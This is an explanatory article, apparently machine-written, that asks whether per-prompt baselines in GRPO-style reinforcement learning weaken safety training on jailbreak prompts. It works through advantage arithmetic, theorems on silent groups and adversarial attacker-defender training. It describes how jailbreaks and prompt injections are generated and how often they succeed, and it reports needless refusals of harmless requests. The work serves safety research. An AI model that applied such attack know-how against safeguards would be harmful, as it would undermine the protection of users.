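# Do per-prompt baselines weaken safety training on adversarial prompts?

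## How safety training uses a baseline, and what the question asks

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help making a weapon, and to keep answering harmless ones. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and a scoring system grades the answer. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make well-graded answers more likely and badly graded ones less likely.

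Most training programs subtract a baseline from each grade before using it. The baseline is usually an estimate of the average grade the model currently gets on that prompt. Subtracting it makes training steadier, and researchers did this for that reason long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to chatbots.

An adversarial prompt is one that a person writes, or a program searches for, to make a model give a harmful answer. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to such a prompt almost every time. Its average grade on that prompt is then close to the minimum, so another harmful answer scores barely below average, and subtracting the average removes almost all of the penalty. This routine step might therefore weaken safety training on the prompts that need it most, though whether it does depends partly on what "weaken" means.

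### From a graded answer to an update

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a very simple way to grade responses during safety training. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. A second model, the judge, labels each of its responses. On a harmful request, a refusal or a change of subject passes and an answer fails. On a harmless request, the grades are reversed, because otherwise a model could earn full marks by refusing everything. Beam's training data included one harmless task for every five harmful ones, but the reinforcement learning stage still cut compliance with harmless requests by 10.5% while raising refusals of harmful ones by 8.3%, both relative to the model before that stage.

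For harmful requests alone, a simple reward is enough, with 0 for a safe answer and −1 for a harmful one. The harm rate h is the probability that the current model answers a given prompt harmfully, and the safe rate is 1 − h.

Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, and πθ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x. The methods in question are policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the parameters after each answer by

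Δθ = α · R(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

R(x, y) is the reward, and α is a small positive step size. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. The formula treats a whole answer as a single action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that this suits language models because the reward arrives only once the answer is complete.

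These updates are noisy because they rest on a small sample of the answers a model could give, and because the raw size of the rewards can obscure the difference between safe and harmful answers. Suppose the developers added 10 to every reward, so that a harmful answer earned 9 and a safe one 10. The gap between them would be unchanged, but the updates would strongly push up the probability of every sampled answer, including harmful ones. The model would learn which kind is better only from the slightly larger push on safe answers.

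The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), chosen without looking at the answer being scored:

Δθ = α · (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The difference R(x, y) − b(x) is the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the baseline, where the advantage is positive, and less likely if it scores below. The further below the baseline an answer scores, the more strongly training lowers its probability.

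*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) defines a value function V as the expected return from a state, and an advantage function as a measure of how good an action is compared with the others available in that state. When the action is a whole answer, the state is just the prompt x, and V(x) is the average reward the model earns on that prompt. Under the convention above, V(x) = −h. A baseline b(x) that estimates V(x) for the particular prompt is called a per-prompt baseline.

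Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call V(x) the baseline that minimises the noise. This is slightly simplified, because the baseline that does so also depends on the size of the gradient for each possible answer, which takes a lot of computation to find (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Shrinking the Variance*). V(x) is a substitute that takes less computation and has become the standard choice.

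### Where the baseline comes from

Nobody can read V(x) off a model, so training has to estimate it.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) normally does this with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward from the prompt and the answer so far. The critic makes a new prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the advantage can change within an answer. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and Xu and Ding describe its training as notoriously unstable. PPO also limits step size. The program samples a batch of answers, computes their advantages, and takes a few gradient steps on that batch, tracking the ratio between each token's new probability and its old one. Once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the advantage calls for, a rule called clipping cuts off any further push on that token.

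Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, takes the mean reward of this group as the baseline, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In a group of eight with seven harmful answers and one safe one, the mean reward is −0.875, so each harmful answer has an advantage of −0.125 and the safe one has +0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these to about −0.38 and +2.65. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal. Groups are small because generating answers takes a lot of compute. Zeng and colleagues report that even industrial training often uses 16 or fewer answers per prompt. With so few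 answers, the group mean can be a rough estimate of V(x).

The group mean also doesn't strictly follow the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer being scored, since that answer's own reward is part of the mean. The leave-one-out baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues favour, fixes this by averaging only the other answers in the group. In the same group of eight, a harmful answer then gets about −0.14 and the safe one +1. Xu and Ding also use a per-prompt baseline, but without groups. Their method keeps a running estimate for each prompt from earlier answers to it and discounts old results as the model changes, so it needs only one new answer for an update.

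Other baselines don't depend on the prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues describe one that averages all the rewards so far in training. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean over a whole batch of prompts, typically a thousand or more answers. If 10% of the answers in a batch are harmful, the baseline is −0.1, and a harmful answer has an advantage of −0.9 whether its prompt almost never gets a harmful answer from the model or almost always does.

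Some methods combine per-prompt and batch statistics. Zeng and colleagues propose a weighted average of the per-prompt mean and the batch mean, with more weight on the batch mean when the per-prompt estimates are noisy. Hu and colleagues offer a second version of their method that subtracts the group mean and then uses the batch statistics. An algorithm's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether its baseline depends on the prompt.

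### How adversarial prompts reach the training set

The usual adversarial prompt in safety training is the jailbreak. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines it as a prompt that adds framing, such as roleplay or a hypothetical scenario, to an otherwise unchanged harmful request to get past a model's refusal training.

For Beam, Reflection AI collected such prompts from its own red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the model to find its failures), jailbreaks that people had written for outside vendors, and synthetic jailbreaks from the security company Gray Swan. The judge receives the plain harmful request behind each jailbreak, which helps it grade answers to attacks that hide the request in a code or among innocent questions. Before reinforcement learning begins, Reflection AI also drops any task that the model already handles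 reliably. This saves computing time, and it means the remaining harmful prompts tend to have higher harm rates.

OpenAI has gone further and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red* that collections of attacks from human red-teamers, prompted models and real incidents are limited in size, so a model can learn to resist the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to new ones. GPT-Red trains against varied defender models that are also in training. The attacker earns reward for a valid failure, and a defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Much of this work concerns prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, file or message for the model to follow, though it also covers jailbreaks. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate training prompts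 for GPT-5.6, and weaker precursors for its earlier production models from GPT-5.2 onwards.

An attacker rewarded for succeeding will tend to produce prompts on which the current model has a high harm rate, so such prompts are a normal part of adversarial training. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with harmful prompts and all-or-nothing safety rewards, and found that every answer was harmful in half of the groups of eight. They argue that comparing answers within a group can provide too little signal for safety, which is a version of the general worry about baselines.

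### The arithmetic behind the worry

A perfect per-prompt baseline equals the model's true expected reward, which is −h when the harm rate is h. With this baseline, a harmful answer gets a reward of −1, so its advantage is −1 − (−h) = −(1 − h). A safe answer gets a reward of 0, so its advantage is 0 − (−h) = +h.

| Harm rate h | Perfect baseline | Advantage of a harmful answer | Advantage of a safe answer |
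|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.99 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

With no baseline, a harmful answer would get −1 and a safe one 0 in every row. The perfect baseline hardly changes these values for a prompt that the model nearly always resists. For a prompt that nearly always gets a harmful answer, the baseline cuts the penalty on that answer to a hundredth of its original size. It also raises the safe answer's advantage from 0 to +0.99, but the model gives a safe answer only about once in a hundred tries. The gap between the two advantages is always 1, the same as the gap between the raw rewards.

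These figures are the same whether the developer penalizes harmful answers or rewards safe ones. If a safe answer earned 1 and a harmful one 0, the perfect baseline would be 1 − h, and both columns of advantages would stay the same. Without a baseline the choice matters a lot, because a harmful answer that earns 0 produces no update. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the figures, but it rescales both advantages on a prompt by the same factor.

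### Three readings of "weaker pressure"

Safety pressure is how strongly training lowers the harm rate on a prompt. People who say a baseline weakens it can be referring to different quantities.

"Weaken" may refer to the push against each harmful sample. For a harmful answer to a prompt with h = 0.99, the advantage is −0.01 with a perfect per-prompt baseline and −1 with no baseline, so the baseline does weaken training in this sense. The dispute is over its effect on the expected gradient for the prompt and on the harm rate after training.

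The expected gradient is the average update over all the answers the model might sample for a prompt, weighted by their probability. In a hundred samples at h = 0.99, a perfect baseline yields about 99 tiny pushes against harmful answers and one large push towards a safe one. With no baseline, there are 99 large pushes against harmful answers and none towards the safe one. Pushes on different answers point in different directions in parameter space, so their sizes alone don't determine which set has the larger sum. Lambert gives the textbook result that a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average unchanged. It is still an open question how far that result applies to real algorithms, which use small groups, clipping and division by the standard deviation.

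Developers ultimately care about the harm rate after training, which doesn't follow directly from the expected gradient. Two training runs can start with the same expected gradient and still end with different harm rates, because each takes a limited number of steps from a limited number of sampled answers. A fair test would train the same model twice on the same prompts with the same number of samples, changing only the baseline, and then compare h on adversarial prompts. The result could also depend on what replaces the per-prompt baseline. Safe answers get no push of their own under a fixed penalty of −1, but a batch-wide average gives them a small push whose size depends on how the model does on the other prompts in the batch.

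## The case that baselines remove pressure on prompts that defeat the model

With a perfect baseline, a harmful answer to a prompt with h = 0.99 still gets a penalty of 0.01. GRPO usually gives it no penalty, because its baseline is the mean reward of a small group of answers, and at that harm rate the whole group is usually harmful. Chen and colleagues base their criticism of GRPO on this. They prove one theorem about how often a group provides no safety signal, and another about how training changes the model when the signal is missing.

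### How often a group is silent

The first theorem treats the G answers in a group as independent draws from the current model, each either safe or harmful. All of them are harmful with probability h^G, and all are safe with probability (1 − h)^G. Otherwise the group is mixed, so

P(mixed) = 1 − h^G − (1 − h)^G

Only a mixed group lets GRPO compare a safe answer with a harmful one. For groups of eight, the formula gives these values:

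| Harm rate h | All harmful | All safe | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 43% | under 0.1% | 57% |
| 0.99 | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 99% | under 0.1% | 1% |

GRPO treats an all-harmful group exactly like an all-safe one, because subtracting the group mean removes whatever reward all the answers share. Eight harmful answers with a reward of −1 each end up with advantages of zero, as do eight safe answers with a reward of 0 each, though the model needs to change only in the first case.

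Without a baseline, the safe group would still produce no update, since its rewards are 0, but the harmful group would produce eight full-sized pushes. The baseline removes that pressure, which exists only because harmful answers earn −1 here. If they earned 0, there would be no pressure to remove.

A prompt can go a whole training run without giving any training signal. At h = 0.99, about one in 13 groups of eight answers is mixed. If training visits such a prompt three times and samples eight answers each time, there is a 79% chance that none of them is safe. Even with 16 answers per group, 85% of groups are entirely harmful, and a group needs 69 answers to have an even chance of being mixed. The one safe answer in a mixed group gets a very large push, and the main reply to Chen and colleagues is that such pushes make up for the loss on average. But a prompt that never has a mixed group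 during the run gets no such push.

Chen and colleagues expect harm rates near 0 or 1 to be common in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Earlier training has made these models consistent, so two samples may reason differently and still both be safe or both be unsafe. This matters little near h = 0, where the model already behaves well, but near h = 1 it leaves GRPO with no signal for making the model safer.

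### What the entropy bonus does in a silent group

A silent group can still change the model, because GRPO's objective often has two further terms. One is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. The other is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many different answers, so that it keeps exploring. When every advantage is zero, only these two terms remain for that prompt:

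J = −λ_KL · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ_H · H(π)

π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, H is entropy, and the two λs are weights that the developer sets. No term in J depends on whether an answer is safe.

The second theorem considers a set of answers within local reach of the current model and assumes that all of them are harmful and earn the same reward. Chen and colleagues then look for the probabilities that make J as large as possible. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

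π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

If both weights are positive, α lies between 0 and 1. Raising probabilities to such a power brings them closer together, so common answers lose probability and rare ones gain it. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1.0 in their training, which makes α one half, so each probability becomes its square root and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the reference model chooses among three kinds of harmful answer with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The new probabilities are about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The harmful answers have become more varied but the model is no safer, a result Chen and colleagues call unsafe diversification.

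The theorem shows less about safety than it appears to, because it assumes that every answer in the set is harmful. The harm rate within the set therefore stays at 1 whatever the entropy bonus does. If the set also contained a refusal, the same formula could make the refusal more likely. For example, if a single harmful answer had a probability of 99% and a refusal had 1%, the square-root rule would raise the refusal to 9%. But if the 99% were spread evenly over a thousand different harmful answers, the refusal would fall to 0.3%. The effect of the bonus therefore depends on how many distinct harmful answers the set contains alongside the safe ones, and Chen and colleagues note that the bonus does not inherently favor harm.

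The problem can remain even without the entropy bonus. In that case, α equals 1 and the solution is the reference model itself, so a silent group pulls the model back towards its behaviour before safety training, at least on that prompt. Updates from other prompts may counteract this pull because all prompts share the same parameters, but neither theorem covers this effect.

### What Chen and colleagues measured

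All-harmful groups made up half of the groups in Chen and colleagues' preliminary study of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which is often enough for the theorems to matter. On the more difficult prompts, the harm rate stayed high while the semantic entropy of the harmful answers rose throughout training. The second theorem predicts this rise in semantic entropy, which measures variety of meaning rather than wording.

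The figure of one half also suggests that the model almost always failed on some prompts and almost always resisted others. If every prompt had the same harm rate, that rate would have to be about 0.92 for half of the groups to be all harmful. Before safety training, the models' average harm rates on standard tests were much lower. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 35% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and to 38% of those in WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks. The 7B DeepSeek model did so on 57% and 53%. Even at a uniform harm rate of 0.57, the highest of these, only about 1% of groups would be all harmful. The training prompts may have been harder than the tests, but a wide spread in harm rates is a more natural explanation.

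This happened without a specialised attacker. For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues reused the training data from *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which took its prompts from an existing safety dataset. Lee and colleagues had noticed a related problem, that sampling directly from a model can yield very few safe answers to harmful prompts.

The preliminary study shows that silent groups are common, but not that the baseline kept the harm rate high. It includes no matching run without a baseline, and GRPO still lowered Qwen3-8B's harm rate on HarmBench from 35% to 28%. Silent groups are common partly because the reward is all-or-nothing. If the judge grades harm on a scale, eight harmful answers will usually get slightly different rewards, so the group won't be silent. But some of those harmful answers will then have positive advantages, as Chen and colleagues point out,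 and training will make them more likely.

### Whether successful attacks have harm rates near 1

The argument is also that the pressure disappears exactly where the model is weakest, which is true only if successful attacks have harm rates close to 1. An attack with h = 0.5 is a serious safety failure, but 99% of its groups contain both harmful and harmless responses, which still give GRPO ample training signal.

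Published attack success rates usually don't show how h varies across requests. An attack with a 90% success rate could have h = 0.9 on every request, or h = 1 on 90% of them and h = 0 on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires many attempts on each request.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) made 100 jailbreak attempts per request and found that the distribution of success rates had two peaks. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, a long tail succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded. This supports the worry that baselines remove pressure on prompts that defeat the model. However, the prompt may vary between attempts, so the success rate for a request isn't quite the same as the harm rate of one fixed prompt.

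The distribution of harm rates across prompts makes a large difference to GRPO. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each success probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and updates the estimate as results come in. The same method can predict what follows an all-harmful group. If all harm rates are equally likely beforehand and a prompt has just produced eight harmful answers out of eight, the next group of eight has a 47% chance of being mixed. If harm rates instead cluster near 0 and 1 (a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.1), the chance is only 7%. The lack of training signal is mostly bad luck and soon ends in the first case, but in the second it will probably last until something else changes the model.

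*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) sampled more heavily, with 100 random variants of each harmful request and up to 300 answers to each variant. Most success rates were low, but they varied widely. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's fitted model puts the typical request at a success rate of about 1%, with two thirds of requests between roughly 0.2% and 7%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the typical rate is about 6%, with two thirds of requests between 1% and 42%. One average can therefore cover very different harm rates. But Biroli tuned the strength of the attack to give average rates of 1% to 5%, so we can't tell from these data how many prompts a determined attacker could bring close to 100%.

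Plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, also produce many silent groups, but in most of them the answers are safe. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 such requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. With five samples per request at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, the label varied on 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. The other requests got the same label five times, and since the models refused 79% to 93% of the time overall, most of those labels must have been refusals. Larsen also found that, within each model, requests with more compliance tended to have less stable labels. So when a model fails on a plain request, it often fails in only some of its samples, which GRPO handles well. Near-certain failure seems more common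 with strong jailbreaks, or in models with little safety training.

### Attacks that rarely succeed

GRPO loses its signal at both ends of the range of h because the formula for mixed groups is symmetrical. A prompt with h = 0.01 produces a mixed group 8% of the time, just like a prompt with h = 0.99. The other 92% of groups for the h = 0.01 prompt provide no signal because every answer is safe.

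Training has little effect both when the model rarely gives harmful answers to a prompt and when it nearly always does, but the baseline causes only the second problem. At h = 0.01, a perfect baseline hardly reduces the penalty on a harmful answer. In a group of eight with one harmful answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns that answer's advantage into −2.65, compared with a raw penalty of 1. Training has little effect here because the model gives a harmful answer only once in a hundred samples, and removing the baseline wouldn't change that. At h = 0.99, harmful answers are abundant, and the baseline removes nearly all of the penalty on each. The word "exactly" therefore correctly describes where the baseline shrinks the penalty, but not where training has little effect, since that also includes prompts that rarely produce harmful answers.

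Rare failures still matter because an attacker can try again. At h = 0.01, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request. A model acting as judge flagged harm in 50% of cases, while a cruder judge that looked for keywords flagged it in 100%. The gap was wider for attacks in languages with little training data, with a success rate of 96% under the keyword judge and 2.7% under the model judge. A reward based on the keyword judge would make almost every group in those languages look entirely harmful when few of the answers were.

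Training curves also show the signal weakening once a model's responses are nearly all safe. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found that a reasoning model's rewards neared the maximum of 1.0 within the first 40 steps of safety training. After about 100 steps, the policy-gradient part of the loss had shrunk sharply. By then the model had learned to refuse many harmless requests that contained alarming words, and little signal remained to refine its behaviour.

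### Training against an attacker that also learns

An attacker model that trains alongside the defender can keep supplying prompts with high harm rates. If the attacker gets a reward of 1 for each harmful answer and 0 for each safe one, its expected reward on a prompt equals the harm rate, h. Its best possible prompt has h = 1. In theory, this is the worst case for a per-prompt baseline, because every answer in every group from the defender is harmful.

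The closest match to this case is *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which trains an attacker and a defender in turns. The attacker rewrites a harmful request, and its reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a term for correct formatting. In the defender's turn, the attacker is frozen, and the defender samples a group of answers to one attack prompt. GRPO then computes the baseline from the answers to that prompt alone.

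Wen and colleagues prove that at the equilibrium of this game the defender answers every attack safely, provided that a safe refusal is always available. The proof does not establish whether GRPO reaches that equilibrium. A defender that always fails on some prompt is far from equilibrium, but its responses to that prompt all get the same reward, so GRPO gives it zero reward signal there, just as it would at equilibrium.

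The worst case is less severe because the attacker's training has a similar problem. When training the attacker, the program samples a group of attacks on the same request, and the defender answers each once. If every attack succeeds, the attacker's rewards for harm are all equal, so they provide no training signal for that group. GRPO thus gives the attacker very little incentive to raise a harm rate from 0.99 to 1.

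In practice, the defender's harm rate on WildJailbreak fell from 70% to 20% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 66% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on, but the defender adapted quickly, and further progress became increasingly difficult for the attacker.

One of their comparisons fits the worry. With the full method, in which the attacker starts strong and keeps learning, the Qwen defender ended at the 20% harm rate just mentioned. With a frozen attacker it reached 13%, and with a weak, untrained attacker 8%. Harder attacks should produce more all-harmful groups and so less learning. But the defenders with lower harm rates also refused more harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The full method's defender complied with 97% of these, while the other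 two complied with 92% and 88%. Greater general caution could account for the whole difference in harm rates.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found the opposite pattern, also with GRPO. Their defender became safer when it trained against a stronger attacker. Its harm rate on WildJailbreak ended at 32% with a 7B attacker and 21% with a 14B attacker. When they left out the attacker's preliminary training in a separate test, the average harm rate rose from 22% to 32%, though the three runs without it varied widely. Their explanation is that a beginner's attacks almost never succeed, so the defender's responses are nearly all safe and its rewards vary too little for it to learn much.

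Unlike *MAGIC*, Bullwinkel and colleagues run the whole attack several times for each harmful request, so a group contains answers to several different attack prompts. Suppose one attack always works and another always fails. Each would give only groups with tied scores and no training signal on its own, but together they make a mixed group in which the harmful answers to the successful attack are penalized. The group mean is then a baseline for the request rather than the prompt. Their judge also grades answers on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes exact ties less likely.

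A third method, Self-RedTeam, drops per-prompt baselines altogether. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender, and normalized rewards over a whole batch, separately for each role. Half of the starting prompts were harmless, so a defender that failed on every harmful prompt could still earn good rewards on the rest. This kept the batch average well above the reward for a harmful answer. One starting model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed, gave harmful answers to 99% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

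The table shows harm rates on WildJailbreak before and after each kind of training.

| Method | What the defender's baseline averages over | Defender | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A whole batch | Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues | A whole batch | Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 49% |
| Wen and colleagues | Answers to one attack prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 20% |
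| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Answers to several attacks on one request | Qwen2.5-7B, 14B attacker | 86% | 21% |

The first row fits the worry, since a model that failed almost every time recovered under a baseline that kept the penalties large. However, its compliance with harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks fell from 99% to 81%. The Qwen rows are evidence against the worry. Different judges scored them, which is why the same model starts at both 70% and 86%, but Wen and colleagues also used their own judge to test the published Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B. It came out at 44%, compared with 20% for their defender, which was trained with a per-prompt baseline. This doesn't show that per-prompt baselines are better, because the two methods differ in much else, including whether attacker and defender share parameters. It does show that a defender trained with a per-prompt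 baseline can learn against a trained attacker.

Some methods compare answers directly instead of comparing their individual scores. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a separate attacker and defender with a judge that compares answers in pairs. Such a judge can prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers, so the pair still produces an update, though possibly towards a harmful answer. In the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, this defender had a harm rate of 9% on WildJailbreak, against 21% for their own model. But it complied with 81% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for needless refusals, while their model complied with 94%.

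Training may not need to include the most successful attacks. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues ran each of GPT-Red's prompt-injection attacks several times against a defender model and ranked the attacks by average success. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some whole datasets and the entire coding-agent domain. GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% on all of these held-out tests and reached 89% on the best of them. The attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, and the weaker half may have included some that succeeded often. Even so, resistance learned from weaker attacks carried over to stronger ones, so updates from other prompts can still make the model safer on a prompt whose own groups all give no training signal.

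## The case that subtracting a baseline changes nothing on average

The first theorem of Chen and colleagues gives the probability that a group of answers contains a safety signal, but not the size of that signal. When the calculation includes both, subtracting a per-prompt baseline leaves the average update on a prompt essentially unchanged at every harm rate.

### The proof

An update with a baseline differs from one without by a single term, b(x) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x). If that term averages to zero over the answers the model might give, the baseline has no effect on the expected gradient. With x and θ left out of the notation, the average is

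E[b · ∇ log π(y)] = b · Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y)

= b · Σ ∇π(y)

= b · ∇ Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over every possible answer. The second line follows because ∇ log π(y) is ∇π(y) divided by π(y), so multiplying by π(y) leaves ∇π(y). The third follows because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The proof's only condition is that b must be the same number whichever answer the model gives, which allows the first line to move b outside the sum. Lehmann notes that b may still vary with the prompt and may even be random. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that b may also depend on the other answers sampled for the same prompt, because those are independent of the answer in question. So for a prompt with h = 0.99, the expected gradient is the same with a perfect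 baseline of −0.99, a fixed baseline of −0.1, or no baseline.

Han and Hu also describe the expected gradient as a covariance, which measures how much the reward and the direction ∇ log π(y) rise and fall together across answers. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change that covariance.

### How mixed groups make up for silent ones

GRPO's group mean breaks this condition and the leave-one-out baseline satisfies it, but the two are closely related. Write Rᵢ for the reward of answer i, R̄ for the group mean, and bᵢ for the mean of the other G − 1 rewards. The rewards in the group add up to Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so

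R̄ = (Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ) / G

Rᵢ − R̄ = ((G − 1) / G) · (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

Subtracting the group mean gives the unbiased leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. Han and Hu derive this identity, as does *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). The factor doesn't depend on the rewards or on h, so with groups of eight, every prompt keeps exactly 7/8 of its expected gradient, and a slightly larger step size makes up the difference. This holds when answers are sampled from the current model and training uses neither clipping nor division by the standard deviation.

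That may seem hard to square with the silent groups, which make up 92% of groups of eight at h = 0.99. The explanation is that the remaining 8% produce very large updates. If k of the G answers are safe, the average update over the group is

(k(G − k) / G²) · (mean direction of the safe answers − mean direction of the harmful ones)

where "direction" again means ∇ log π(y). The expected gradient has the same form, with h(1 − h) in place of the first factor and averages over all possible answers in place of the group's. At h = 0.99, h(1 − h) is 0.0099. A group with one safe answer in eight has a first factor of 7/64, or about 0.109, which is eleven times as large.

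| Harm rate h | Share of groups that are mixed | Average update from a mixed group, as a multiple of the expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 110 |

In every row the two figures multiply to 7/8, apart from rounding. Chen and colleagues are right that an all-harmful group gives no gradient towards safe answers. But averaged over all the groups a prompt might produce, the gradient does point towards safe answers for any h below 1. At h = 1, the model never produces a safe answer for training to reinforce, so the expected gradient is zero with or without a baseline.

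Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, consider only mixed groups because silent groups don't train the model. They prove that on a prompt the model usually fails, the advantages in a mixed group are too low on average. At h = 0.99, with one safe answer in eight, the safe answer gets +0.875 instead of its true advantage of +0.99, and each harmful answer gets −0.125 instead of −0.01.

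But all-harmful groups have an error in the other direction, because their answers get 0 instead of −0.01. Advantages are on average 0.119 too low in mixed groups and 0.01 too high in all-harmful groups, which are twelve times as common, so the two errors cancel. Yang and colleagues say that their result holds only within mixed groups and that the average error over all groups is zero. They also show that giving hard prompts extra weight improves results on five mathematics benchmarks. That is a reason to consider reweighting, but it doesn't show that the group mean had taken weight away. A trainer that discards silent groups and draws new ones until it finds a mixed one already gives hard prompts more weight than the true gradient does.

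The averages depend on visiting each prompt enough times. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, and took their starting difficulties from a large mathematics dataset. Over 150 steps with groups of eight, subtracting the group mean raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 88%. But every prompt drew a new group at every step. A prompt that starts at a 1% success rate is almost certain to get at least one group with both successes and failures if it draws 150 groups, but usually gets none if it draws three.

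### An example with three possible answers

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a jailbreak prompt: harmful answer A with probability 0.60, harmful answer B with probability 0.39, and safe answer S with probability 0.01. The model is a softmax policy, so each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Training adjusts the three scores directly, with a small step size η. Adding ∇ log π for a sampled answer to the scores raises that answer's score by one minus its probability and lowers each other answer's score by that other answer's probability.

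Without a baseline, sampling A earns −1, which reverses those signs. A's score falls by 0.40η, while B's rises by 0.39η and S's by 0.01η. A loses about 0.187η of probability, more than 99% of which goes to B. S, the safe answer, gains only 0.00098η.

Sampling B lowers P(S), the probability of the safe answer, by 0.00112η. The score of A rises by 0.60η and that of S by only 0.01η, so A gains all the probability that B loses and a little of S's. Sampling S gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing.

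With a baseline of −0.99, the advantage of a harmful answer is −0.01, so the first two effects are a hundred times smaller. The safe answer now has an advantage of +0.99, and sampling it raises P(S) by 0.0148η.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Change in P(S), no baseline | Change in P(S), baseline −0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 0.60 | +0.00098η | +0.00001η |
| B (harmful) | 0.39 | −0.00112η | −0.00001η |
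| S (safe) | 0.01 | 0 | +0.0148η |
| Average | | +0.00015η | +0.00015η |

The averages agree, as expected from the proof. The example also shows that the full penalty does little for safety here. It mostly moves probability from one harmful answer to the other, and the pushes on A and B largely cancel in their effect on S. If there were only one harmful answer, any probability it lost would have to go to the safe one.

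### Noise, and what happens over many steps

Developers use baselines to reduce noise, but by one measure this baseline increases it. The change in P(S) from a single sample has a standard deviation of about 0.0010η without the baseline and 0.0015η with it, because the baseline makes nearly all of the effect come from one sample in a hundred.

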